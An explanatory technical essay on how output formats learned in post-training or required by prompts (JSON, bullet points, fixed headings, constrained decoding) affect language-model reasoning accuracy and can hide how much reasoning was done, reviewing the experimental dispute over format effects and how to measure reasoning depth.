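# How output formats learned in post-training affect and conceal a language model's reasoning

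## Output templates and the ways they could affect reasoning

A large language model is a program that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Assistants tend to answer in recognisable forms, such as a run of bullet points, a report under fixed headings, a required set of fields, or an answer of about the usual length. These recurring forms are output templates. A template might affect only the layout of an answer, but it might also alter the reasoning, because a language model does part of its reasoning in the text that the template shapes.

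### Writing as working memory

A model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including the user's question and its own output, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks one token, which is added to the text before the next step. In symbols, step $t$ draws $x_t$ from $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$.

In each cycle, the model runs through the same fixed stack of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing a token. This is a problem for tasks where each step depends on the previous result, such as a long calculation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the model's depth bounds the number of serial computations when there are no intermediate tokens, and that $T$ intermediate tokens raise the possible number to $T$.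 Each result the model writes becomes input for the next cycle, so the text serves as working memory. The proofs reviewed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) use this memory to simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by having the language model write out the machine's state and tape contents as it goes.

The gain depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that written steps barely extend what a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) can do if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A number of steps proportional to the input's length adds a clear new ability, and a polynomial number is enough for every problem solvable in polynomial time. These theorems describe what a model could compute with some setting of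 its weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained model uses the steps it writes.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of Olmo 3 Think, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 32% on competition geometry, but answers to the open-ended requests in the Alpaca set got no worse. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the models use written reasoning as working memory, though some of the drop may have occurred because they weren't trained to answer without it.

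Only text that comes before a conclusion can influence it. Reasons written afterwards to justify the conclusion can't change it unless the model revises what it has already written. A template that opens with "Recommendation" therefore makes the model commit to a recommendation before it has written any of its visible reasons.

### Chat template, output template, reasoning trace

"Template" also has a more technical meaning. A chat template is the set of markers placed in a model's input to show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Users normally don't see these markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation from a company that distributes open models, explains that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Two assistants built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers: one encloses the user's message between a pair of instruction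 marks, and the other puts a role label before every turn.

Mistakes with these markers can look like a collapse of reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on how it built that family of models, describes a case. When its researchers put special chat markers into data from a late stage of pretraining, the model's GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it scored 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it was emitting stray markers that mostly broke the program that extracts answers for scoring. Every experiment on format runs some risk of mistaking a scoring failure like this for a loss of reasoning.

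An output template, by contrast, concerns the answer the user reads. The user can request a template in the prompt, software can enforce it token by token, or the model can use it unprompted out of a habit learned in post-training. Most prompt experiments test requested formats. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), for example, reports losses of accuracy when the prompt requires a format. Habitual formats may affect reasoning differently.

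The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Many recent models keep it in a separate field, hidden from the user, but the output template can still affect it. According to Hugging Face, a developer who supplies the first words of the answer closes the reasoning block, so the model cannot continue inside it. Someone who forces a reply to open in a set form may therefore switch off the reasoning without meaning to.

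### How post-training instils habits of form

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and example responses, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. That objective doesn't distinguish an example's content from its format, so the model learns both. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) aims to make precise the hypothesis that alignment training teaches little except format. The examples can also teach a model to leave out its written reasoning. For the Instruct version of *Olmo 3*, meant for everyday chat, the developers started with a model already trained to write reasoning traces. They fine-tuned it on examples from which they had deleted any traces, and it then gave succinct answers without them.

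Preference training works from comparisons. Each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. At the start of training, the average update points along

$$\nabla \log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \nabla \log \pi(\text{rejected}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. Anything that differs systematically between the two sides survives the averaging, whether or not it has to do with quality. Length is the obvious case. In one of the Olmo 3 preference sets, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs. The developers capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat data, at some cost in maths scores that later training more than made good. Layout can act in the same way: *Exploring the Limits of the Delta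 Learning Hypothesis* (2026) traces unstable training and weaker performance to bold type and hash marks, which let the model tell chosen from rejected answers without regard to content.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found that preference training could greatly change the form of a model's answers while barely changing their accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions from memory about articles it had studied. In about two thirds of their preference pairs, the rejected answer was factually correct and differed from the chosen one only in style. A method that corrects only for length shortened the model's answers to "Answer:" and a letter, and the model scored 57.3%. Their own method, which cancels out style as a whole, produced answers of about 200 words that set out the recalled grounds for the choice, and the model scored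 59.2%. It had scored 56.2% before any preference training. One method's answers were about a hundred times longer than the other's, but the scores differed by only two percentage points, about as much as they varied between training runs. The task was recall, which takes few reasoning steps, so the result might differ for long chains of inference.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for its own answers. These scores often come from a reward model trained on preference data, which can pass raters' taste for formatting on to the language model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing lists from a preference set, then added back pairs, amounting to 0.7% of the data, in which the answer with a list was always preferred. The resulting reward model preferred the list version of otherwise identical answers 77.5% of the time,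 up from 51%.

Other reward schemes check only whether the final answer is correct, but they can still change the format a model writes in. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch on maths solutions in several formats, some in code and some in ordinary language, then rewarded only correct answers. Within one pass over the training questions, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost exclusively in one format. This was usually the format in which the model had been most accurate, but in one run it was a less accurate one, and overall accuracy fell. A billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture settled on ordinary language instead of code. In this experiment a format was also a method of solution, since a program and a paragraph of arithmetic reach a number in different ways, so separating "form" from "reasoning" would make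 little sense.

Once learned, such habits are hard to remove during inference. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, fine-tuning on the traces of two teacher models removed 62% of the variety in meaning among a model's answers to the same prompt, and suppressing the trace during inference did not restore it. How a trained model behaves when told to drop a format is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it had never learned the format.

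### Measuring depth of reasoning

"Depth" is vague, so we tie it here to three things researchers can measure: accuracy on problems that take several steps, whether the steps the conclusion needs are present, and how much the conclusion changes when those steps change.

Accuracy is the easiest to score, but a correct answer may come from recall or a lucky guess. Checking for the needed steps requires a judgement about the text. *C2-Faith* (2026) separates causality (whether each step follows from what came before) from coverage (whether any necessary step is missing). An argument can pass on causality and still leave out a necessary step.

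Even a complete set of steps may be narration, with the answer coming from somewhere else in the network. Tests of sensitivity look for this by interfering with the steps. The design in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step, cuts everything after it and looks for a change in the prediction. Another measure, which *LIFT* (2025) uses, removes step $i$ and all later steps and records how far the log-probability of the answer drops:

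$$\log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

with $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the steps. A drop near zero means that the earlier steps had already settled the matter.

How much a model's answer appears to depend on its written steps varies with the test used. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B lookup puzzles built from invented words, where each step finds the entity that the next step needs. When they replaced an entity in the written step, the final answer switched to the one implied by the replacement in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and swapped the model's internal activations at that step, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases. Text editing therefore seems to overstate the dependence, though most of the steps did matter. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B,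 swapping activations switched the answer in 54.8% of cases overall, and in only about 30% on six-step puzzles. Both models wrote their steps in the same numbered format because the prompt required it.

Length is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared token counts with accuracy for eight model variants on four hard maths and science benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.59, meaning that longer outputs were more often wrong. Hard questions tend to produce both long attempts and wrong ones, so this does not show that the extra length caused the errors, but it does rule out treating length as a measure of depth. For one model on its lowest reasoning setting, the correlation was positive on three of the four benchmarks. This fits the pattern described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning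 Models* (2026), where accuracy rises with length up to a point and then declines. Extra tokens allow a model to do more computation, but it may use them to repeat itself.

Counting headings is probably worse. Chen and colleagues also looked at how early in the model's layers each token's prediction settles. In one example, predictions for stock and function words settled in shallow layers, while those for tokens following an operator such as "+" or "=" settled much deeper. A heading that appears in every answer is highly predictable, so its tokens probably settle early too.

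### One question in three forms

This example is invented, not written by a model. A library has three years left on its lease, and its boiler has failed. A repair costs £4,000 and a new boiler costs £9,000. The repaired boiler would cost £1,000 a year more to run than a new one. Which should the library choose?

In prose:

> The lease ends in three years, so only three years of running costs matter. Over that time the repaired boiler costs £3,000 more to run, which brings its total to £7,000, compared with £9,000 for a new one. The library should therefore repair the boiler unless it expects to renew the lease, because a new boiler is cheaper beyond five years.

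In bullets:

> - Repair costs £4,000; a new boiler costs £9,000
> - The repaired boiler costs £1,000 a year more to run
> - The lease ends in three years
> - Recommendation: repair

Under fixed headings:

> Recommendation: Repair the boiler.
>
> Benefits: Saves £5,000 up front.
>
> Risks: Higher running costs; an old boiler may fail again.
>
> Next steps: Get two quotes and book the work.

The prose version explains that the lease matters because it limits which running costs count. It then adds up the total, draws a conclusion from it and gives the condition that would reverse that conclusion. The bullets contain every fact from the question but none of the reasoning that connects them. A reader could work out the total, but someone who had simply picked the lower price could have written the same four bullets. The version under headings omits the lease because none of the headings requires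 it, so it also omits the reason why higher running costs are acceptable. However, the "Risks" heading prompts a point missing from the prose version, that the old boiler may break down again.

### Four possible effects

The template may change only the presentation. The model would then do the same calculation every time, and the bulleted answer would just leave it out. If so, accuracy would be the same across formats, and if the lease in the question had eight years left, the recommendation would switch to a new boiler in all three versions.

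The template may change the computation. The prose version states the £7,000 figure before the recommendation, where the model can use it. The bulleted version omits the figure, and the version with headings gives the answer in its first line. A model with no separate reasoning trace could therefore take fewer steps or settle on a conclusion too early. If so, the template should reduce accuracy more on problems that need more steps, and less when the model can work freely before formatting anything.

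A template can also change which considerations a response includes, as the lease and the second breakdown show. Tests with one correct answer will mostly miss this. Detecting it requires comparing responses written under different templates to see which points appear in only some of them, and whether the missing points would have changed the decision.

Finally, the template may conceal how much work the model did. The library's four headings would look equally complete whether the model had estimated the costs carefully or not at all. A reasoning trace makes the template less likely to damage the computation, since the model can do the calculation there, but it makes concealment more likely, because the user sees only the final answer. Detecting concealment requires checking the answer against evidence the user does not have, such as the trace, the model's activations, or its answers to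 altered versions of the question.

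## The first format experiments and the dispute over them

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started the debate over whether requiring a format makes a language model reason worse. They studied JSON, XML and YAML, three formats for exchanging data between programs. Each puts information into labelled fields, so a program can read the "answer" field instead of searching a paragraph for the answer. Developers therefore had good reason to require these formats, but Tam and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how the formats affected the answers.

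### Three ways to impose a format

The loosest restriction Tam and colleagues tried was two-pass generation, in which the model answered in prose and a second prompt had it convert the answer to the required format. A stricter method put the format in the original prompt, which asked for one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that providers offer to make a model's output valid JSON. The researchers assumed that it works by constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. The prose baseline also had some structure, since its prompts asked for reasoning first and then a final answer.

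Three of the tasks need several steps: the GSM8K word problems, Last Letter Concatenation and Shuffled Objects. In Last Letter Concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the names in a list, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes NRDN. In Shuffled Objects, it reads a series of swaps between people and works out who holds what at the end. The researchers tested five models with nine prompts per format, pairing each of three task wordings with each of three format wordings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on two of the tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt. The researchers reported JSON-mode averages for only three of the models.

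| Model | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, JSON requested | GSM8K, JSON mode | Last Letter, prose | Last Letter, JSON requested | Last Letter, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – | 57.7 | 56.7 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
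| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – | 56.8 | 39.0 | – |

Across the five models and three reasoning tasks, requesting JSON lowered the score in ten of fifteen comparisons and raised it in the other five. Three of the ten losses were under three points, but GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped 27 points on GSM8K and Llama 3 8B dropped 42 on Last Letter. Gemini lost almost nothing on GSM8K and gained nearly 12 points on Last Letter. Two-pass generation scored about the same as prose for most models.

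Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. GPT-3.5 averaged 25.2% on Last Letter with JSON, but the standard deviation across the nine wordings was 29 points, so at least one prompt must have scored above 50% while others failed almost completely. The same model scored higher with YAML (66.9%) than in prose (56.7%).

The biggest drop from merely requesting JSON was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K. Failed reasoning was probably not the main cause, because a program could not parse 60% of those JSON answers. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, the model scored 87.0%, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. Tam and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that overly restrictive schemas (specifications of the required fields) hinder reasoning. They had better evidence in GPT-3.5, whose score fell 27 points although only 0.13%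 of its JSON answers failed to parse.

### The answer field before the reasoning field

Performance on Last Letter fell almost to zero in JSON mode. Gemini scored 77.0% when the prompt merely asked for JSON and 0.7% in JSON mode, so JSON itself can't be the reason. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to give all the letters before writing any working. They attribute JSON mode's large losses on reasoning tasks in general to the same reversal, but report how often it occurred only for GPT-3.5.

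Here the template did remove useful reasoning, but it did so through the order of two fields, which a developer can change. A later test in the same paper supports this. With an OpenAI feature that guarantees output matching the developer's schema, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% on Last Letter, against 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in prose. It scored slightly below prose on the other two tasks (91.7% against 94.6% on GSM8K, 81.8% against 82.9% on Shuffled Objects). All three gaps between schema and prose are smaller than the standard deviation of the prose scores across prompts. The ordering problem also occurs outside JSON, and *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) connects it with prompts that demand the conclusion first.

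### Better scores on classification

The same paper also has four classification tasks, in which the model picks a label from a fixed set, and the results were quite different. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient profile and chooses among 49 diseases. All five models did better when the prompt requested JSON. Gemma 2 rose from 22.9% to 53.0%, and Gemini rose from 41.6% to 60.3%, then to 84.9% in JSON mode. On a task of sorting financial texts, requesting JSON changed no model's score by more than three points.

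Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrows the possible answers, while a prose reply can give an answer that isn't on the list. One of their medical prompts forbade the reply "Insufficient information", which suggests that models did give such answers. On this account, JSON mode made the models more reliable at naming one of the permitted diseases, not better at diagnosis. But JSON didn't always help. On a task of classifying stereotypes, Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% in prose, 39.5% when the prompt requested JSON, and 74.6% in JSON mode.

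### Kurt's reply

In November 2024, Will Kurt rejected the paper's conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt. The company sells software for structured generation, which makes a model's output fit a specified pattern, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. However, Kurt published his code and worked partly from raw records that Tam and colleagues had released, so anyone can check his objections.

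The most damaging objection concerns the prompts. In a recorded JSON-mode test of Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, the prompt said "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. The prose prompt spelled out the form of the answer. If the model scores worse on the JSON-mode prompt, the cause could be the format or the missing information, and the comparison can't separate them.

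Kurt also re-scored one set of recorded prose answers and found that the score varied by 26 points depending on the method used to extract the final answer. The original researchers had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to pick out the final answer from each response, which gave a score of 57%. A rigid search for "answer is" followed by four letters gave 35%, because it missed replies such as "e-S-S-E". A few looser search patterns gave 61%.

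Finally, Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B, with and without software that enforced the format. Enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. He concluded that structured generation improves performance.

This conclusion is broader than the Last Letter scores support. Both scores come from a prompt that asks for JSON with the reasoning first, and the only difference is whether software enforces that format. They suggest that enforcement does no harm when the prompt already describes the format properly, but they don't compare JSON with prose. Kurt's prose prompt did score lower, at 66% without enforcement, but his JSON prompt also had new instructions and a different worked example, so this comparison has the same fault he had criticized. The same model had averaged 70.1% on the original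 zero-example prose prompts.

His gains are also small, since four percentage points on 150 questions is six questions. And his pattern required the answer to be one of four capital letters, which eliminates some wrong answers without improving the reasoning.

Still, the narrower claim has held up. In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), four constrained-decoding libraries scored between 0 and 3.7 points above unconstrained output on the same three tasks. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) also attribute most of the apparent loss to unequal prompts and formats. These findings are compatible with those of Tam and colleagues, who measured something closer to what a developer would get in 2024 by switching on JSON mode without checking the order of the fields.

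### Separating the format from the rest of the prompt

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tried to settle the dispute using causal inference. They treated a model's result as depending on up to two causes, the format and the instruction, and varied each while holding the other fixed. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o.

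The researchers first matched the prose, JSON, XML and YAML prompts so that only the output format differed. Each prompt asked for the reasoning steps and then the final answer, in nearly the same words. They then varied the instruction by giving the model different personas, such as a maths teacher, chef, detective, judge or artist for GSM8K. The model answered the same questions under each combination of persona and format.

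To test for an effect of format, the researchers compared prose with one structured format, question by question, within each persona. McNemar's test, which they used here, ignores the questions where both formats succeed or both fail. Suppose $b$ questions are right in prose and wrong in JSON, and $c$ are wrong in prose and right in JSON. If the format makes no difference on balance, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and the statistic

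$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

should be small. The test turns this into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real effect. The researchers pooled the p-values across personas, allowing for the fact that the same questions appear each time. They then reversed the roles, holding the format fixed and testing whether the persona mattered.

The two results determine which of four causal diagrams applies: neither the format nor the instruction affects correctness, only the format does, only the instruction does, or both do. If both do, a further test checks whether format and instruction appear linked after controlling for correctness, because two unrelated causes can look related among cases that share an outcome.

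Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested three formats on eight datasets and counted each of the 24 comparisons twice, once at a 5% significance threshold and once at 10%. The five positive scenarios come from three comparisons. JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%, and YAML lowered it on a code-checking task from 83.1% to 79.1%. The last effect was significant only at the 10% threshold. With 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one false positive at 5%, where the study found two effects, and two or three at 10%, where it found three.

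The format request in the JSON test was still part of the prompt, so it might have interacted with the rest of the text. The researchers therefore repeated the test with function calling, where the developer sends the schema separately and the prompt stays the same. The only significant format effect was an improvement on Last Letter.

This is good evidence that, for GPT-4o on tasks like these, a wrapper that puts reasoning before the answer does not generally cause the huge losses seen in 2024. On GSM8K, the model scored 95.4% in prose and 95.1% in JSON. The finding still leaves many questions unanswered.

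A real difference can be non-significant when the sample is small. On a dataset about running IT systems, which had only 40 questions, JSON raised accuracy from 25.0% to 33.0%, but the difference was not significant. McNemar's test also measures the net change in correct answers, so a format could alter the reasoning on many questions without producing a significant result. If JSON made the model fail ten questions it had answered correctly and succeed on ten it had missed, $b-c$ would be zero.

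Accuracy was less stable for GPT-4.1, which fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects under JSON, and for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on GSM8K even when the researchers counted only questions with well-formed output. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason before it answers, showed no significant effect on the three datasets the researchers tried.

The study also scored only final answers and left the quality of the reasoning for later work. All its templates put the reasoning before the answer, so its results don't cover the reversed order that sharply lowered GPT-3.5's scores. It tested only formats requested in a prompt, so it doesn't show how formatting habits learned in post-training affect a model.

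### Large swings in information extraction

*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects of format. It tested 13 open-weight models on seven benchmarks for extracting information from text, in which a model must find the relevant items and label them correctly. Three benchmarks involve named entities, such as people and places, and four involve understanding spoken requests.

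The usual score for this work is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of the true items that it found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a text names four people and the model lists three names, two of them correct, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.57, or 57 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A model can't get a high F1 by listing everything or only its safest guess.

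Lepagnol and colleagues found that changing the output format moved F1 by between 2 and 46 points, depending on the model and dataset, and that the differences were statistically significant. They used standardised prompts and parsers, so careless prompting is a less likely explanation than it was for the 2024 results. They recommend testing the formats on a small sample and choosing the best one for each model and dataset.

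A 46-point swing matters a great deal to anyone building an extraction system, but it doesn't measure lost reasoning. Extraction takes few steps that build on one another, and F1 depends directly on how the model writes down what it has found. A model might recognise that "Paris" is a place and still be marked wrong for using a label the scorer doesn't accept. These results are compatible with the null findings for GPT-4o, since both the models and the tasks differ.

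### Faults in the design of format experiments

The dispute showed that an experiment on format can easily measure something else. The most serious problem is unmatched prompts, and even a mismatch less obvious than a tool the prompt never describes can affect the results. The worked example in one of the original Last Letter prompts contained two names, while the test questions contained four. When Kurt replaced it with a four-name example and reran the prose test, accuracy rose from 61% to 66% by the same flexible search, a bigger change than he got from enforcing the format on any of the three tasks. Researchers can attribute a difference of a few points to format only if the prompts give the same information, and preferably if they repeat the comparison over several wordings.

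Another fault is to count parsing failures as reasoning failures. When Yuan and colleagues tested the small model Phi-3.5-mini on GSM8K and counted only questions that yielded well-formed output, JSON lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.9%, which was not a significant drop. When they counted malformed output as wrong, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 71.1%. Excluding malformed output may leave mostly easier questions, while including it mixes syntax errors with arithmetic errors. The second result matters to developers who need working JSON, but assessing the effect on reasoning requires both.

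The bias can also favour structured output. Tam and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's prose answers on GSM8K scored 43.7% when graded with a strict text search and 75.5% when graded with an AI reader. With the strict search, prose would have scored lower than JSON. Lee and colleagues had a related problem with competition maths. Their automatic checker missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup and so overstated how much the format reduced accuracy. They switched to an AI judge that compared the mathematics.

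Easy tasks can also hide a format's effect, because a model with ability to spare may absorb a burden that would hurt it on harder ones. GPT-4o scored above 90% in prose on three of the eight datasets in the causal study. Fan (2026), *Capacity, Not Format*, tested four models on GSM8K and found that JSON changed their accuracy by at most four points, in line with the null results. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, however, JSON cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5% and left the stronger Sonnet 4.6's almost unchanged. Haiku's loss came largely from responses that hit the token limit before they were complete, so testing on harder questions doesn't by itself show whether the format harmed the reasoning or left too few tokens for it.

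## Experiments that trace where the loss comes from

A format can lower a model's score in several ways. Asking for the format may change how the model approaches the problem. The software that enforces the format may push the model away from the wording it would otherwise use, the template may leave no room for working, or the answer may hit the token limit. Two studies from 2026 try to tell these causes apart. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder, the software that picks each token. Fan compared JSON with a prose prompt that asked for the same content. Both found that models do better when they reason before formatting, but they disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5.

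### The request and the decoder

Constrained decoding changes the model's probabilities at each step. Let $m_t(v)$ be 1 if the grammar (the formal description of the format) allows token $v$ at step $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. The decoder then samples from

$$p_{\text{con}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, m_t(x_t)}{\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\, m_t(v)},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far. Suppose a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.1, and the grammar allows only "yes" and "no". The decoder blocks "probably", and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

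Because this rule works one token at a time, it can distort the model's choices. Suppose an answer may open with A or B, and the model is equally likely to choose either, but it would go on to produce valid output only 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. If you sampled whole answers and discarded the invalid ones, 99% of the rest would open with B. The token-by-token rule opens half of them with A, then forces the model through very unlikely continuations. Researchers have built more elaborate samplers to correct this, and Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy such samplers could recover at best.

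The researchers tested six open-weight models and four available through an API. The three reasoning tasks were MATH-500 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions with four options) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles about working out who has what from a set of clues). A fourth task, WritingBench, tested open-ended writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and for the reasoning tasks each consisted of a reasoning section followed by an answer. The prompt described the grammar, gave two worked examples, or did both, and the researchers ran each version with and without enforcement. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to prose, in percentage points, across the three reasoning tasks, with the models' separate thinking mode off.

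| Model | Prose accuracy (%) | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
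| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues compared four formats with prose on six open-weight models, three tasks and two decoding settings, for a total of 144 comparisons. They applied McNemar's test to each and found 76 significant differences, of which 72 were losses and four were gains. Chance alone would produce about seven, split evenly between losses and gains. The losses were most consistent in maths, where 40 of 48 comparisons showed a significant loss. GPQA had only seven significant differences, but it has only 198 questions, so moderate losses are harder to detect there. Qwen3 32B lost about as much on GPQA as on ZebraLogic.

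Most of the loss came from requesting the format, before the decoder enforced it. With the grammar and examples in the prompt, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect from the request or from enforcement. The request was enough to produce the effect in 36 of these, and it appeared with enforcement alone in the other three.

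When the models were only asked to use the format, 55.7% of their outputs were valid and their accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 61.5% in prose. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs to 92.2%, but accuracy fell to 55.7%. Most of the accuracy loss relative to prose remained when the prompt included both the grammar and the examples.

The averages understate the decoder's effect in some cases. On maths in JSON, the six open models lost a mean of 6.6 points when the prompt requested the format and about 11 when software enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on maths when asked for XML and 59.4 when XML was enforced. Its answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and many contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the calculation should have been. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with an identical enforced prompt. Lee and colleagues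 suspect that the newer model's training in structured output covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. If they are right, post-training caused this loss, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### Can enforcement lower accuracy by itself?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it can't. Fix the prompt and the reasoning the model has already written, and suppose that the grammar allows the correct answer $Y^*$. At each step along that answer, let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Constrained decoding divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so

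$$P_{\text{con}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. Blocking wrong turns can only make the right path more likely.

The argument holds only if the reasoning is fixed. If the grammar also covers the reasoning, as it does when a JSON object has a "reasoning" field, the mask can change what the model writes there, and the researchers acknowledge that accuracy could rise or fall. In their experiments on open models, enforcement matched or beat the same prompt without enforcement. But much of the gain came from constraints that encoded something about the answer, as Kurt's four-letter pattern did, so it isn't good evidence about how much the format reduces accuracy.

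Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports evidence against the claim that enforcement is harmless. He tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds. Asking for JSON raised accuracy by 4.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.7 for gpt-oss-20b, and lowered it by 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Enforcing the grammar with the same request then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.4 for gpt-oss and 25.3 for Llama, whose score fell from 80.5% to 55.2%.

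Verma concludes that the decoder causes the accuracy loss from formatting, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. They probably disagree partly because they used different tasks, since GSM8K is easy enough to hide a loss that shows up in competition maths. Task difficulty doesn't explain Llama's 25-point drop, though. In Kurt's test, enforcing the format slightly improved the GSM8K score of the closely related Llama 3 8B, so the drop isn't a fixed weakness of the Llama family. It could come from the particular grammar or from the software, and we can't determine which from accuracy scores alone. I would trust the finding that enforcing a format usually lowers accuracy little more than requesting it does, but I wouldn't assume it holds for any given model without testing it.

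### What a short answer can't compute

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that some output grammars limit which problems a transformer can solve. If a grammar allows only a finite set of final answers, such as "yes" and "no", and leaves no room for intermediate steps, the transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a width that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so it can take a majority vote, for example. Because their depth is fixed, these circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

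If the grammar allows finitely many answers, the longest has a fixed number of tokens $N$, however long the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a circuit of some fixed depth $C$ can simulate the production of a single token. Masking adds only a multiplication by zeros and ones, so the depth per token stays fixed. Stacking $N$ of these circuits gives a depth of about $N \times C$, which is also fixed. A TC⁰ circuit can therefore compute the whole answer, so under such a grammar the model can solve only problems in TC⁰.

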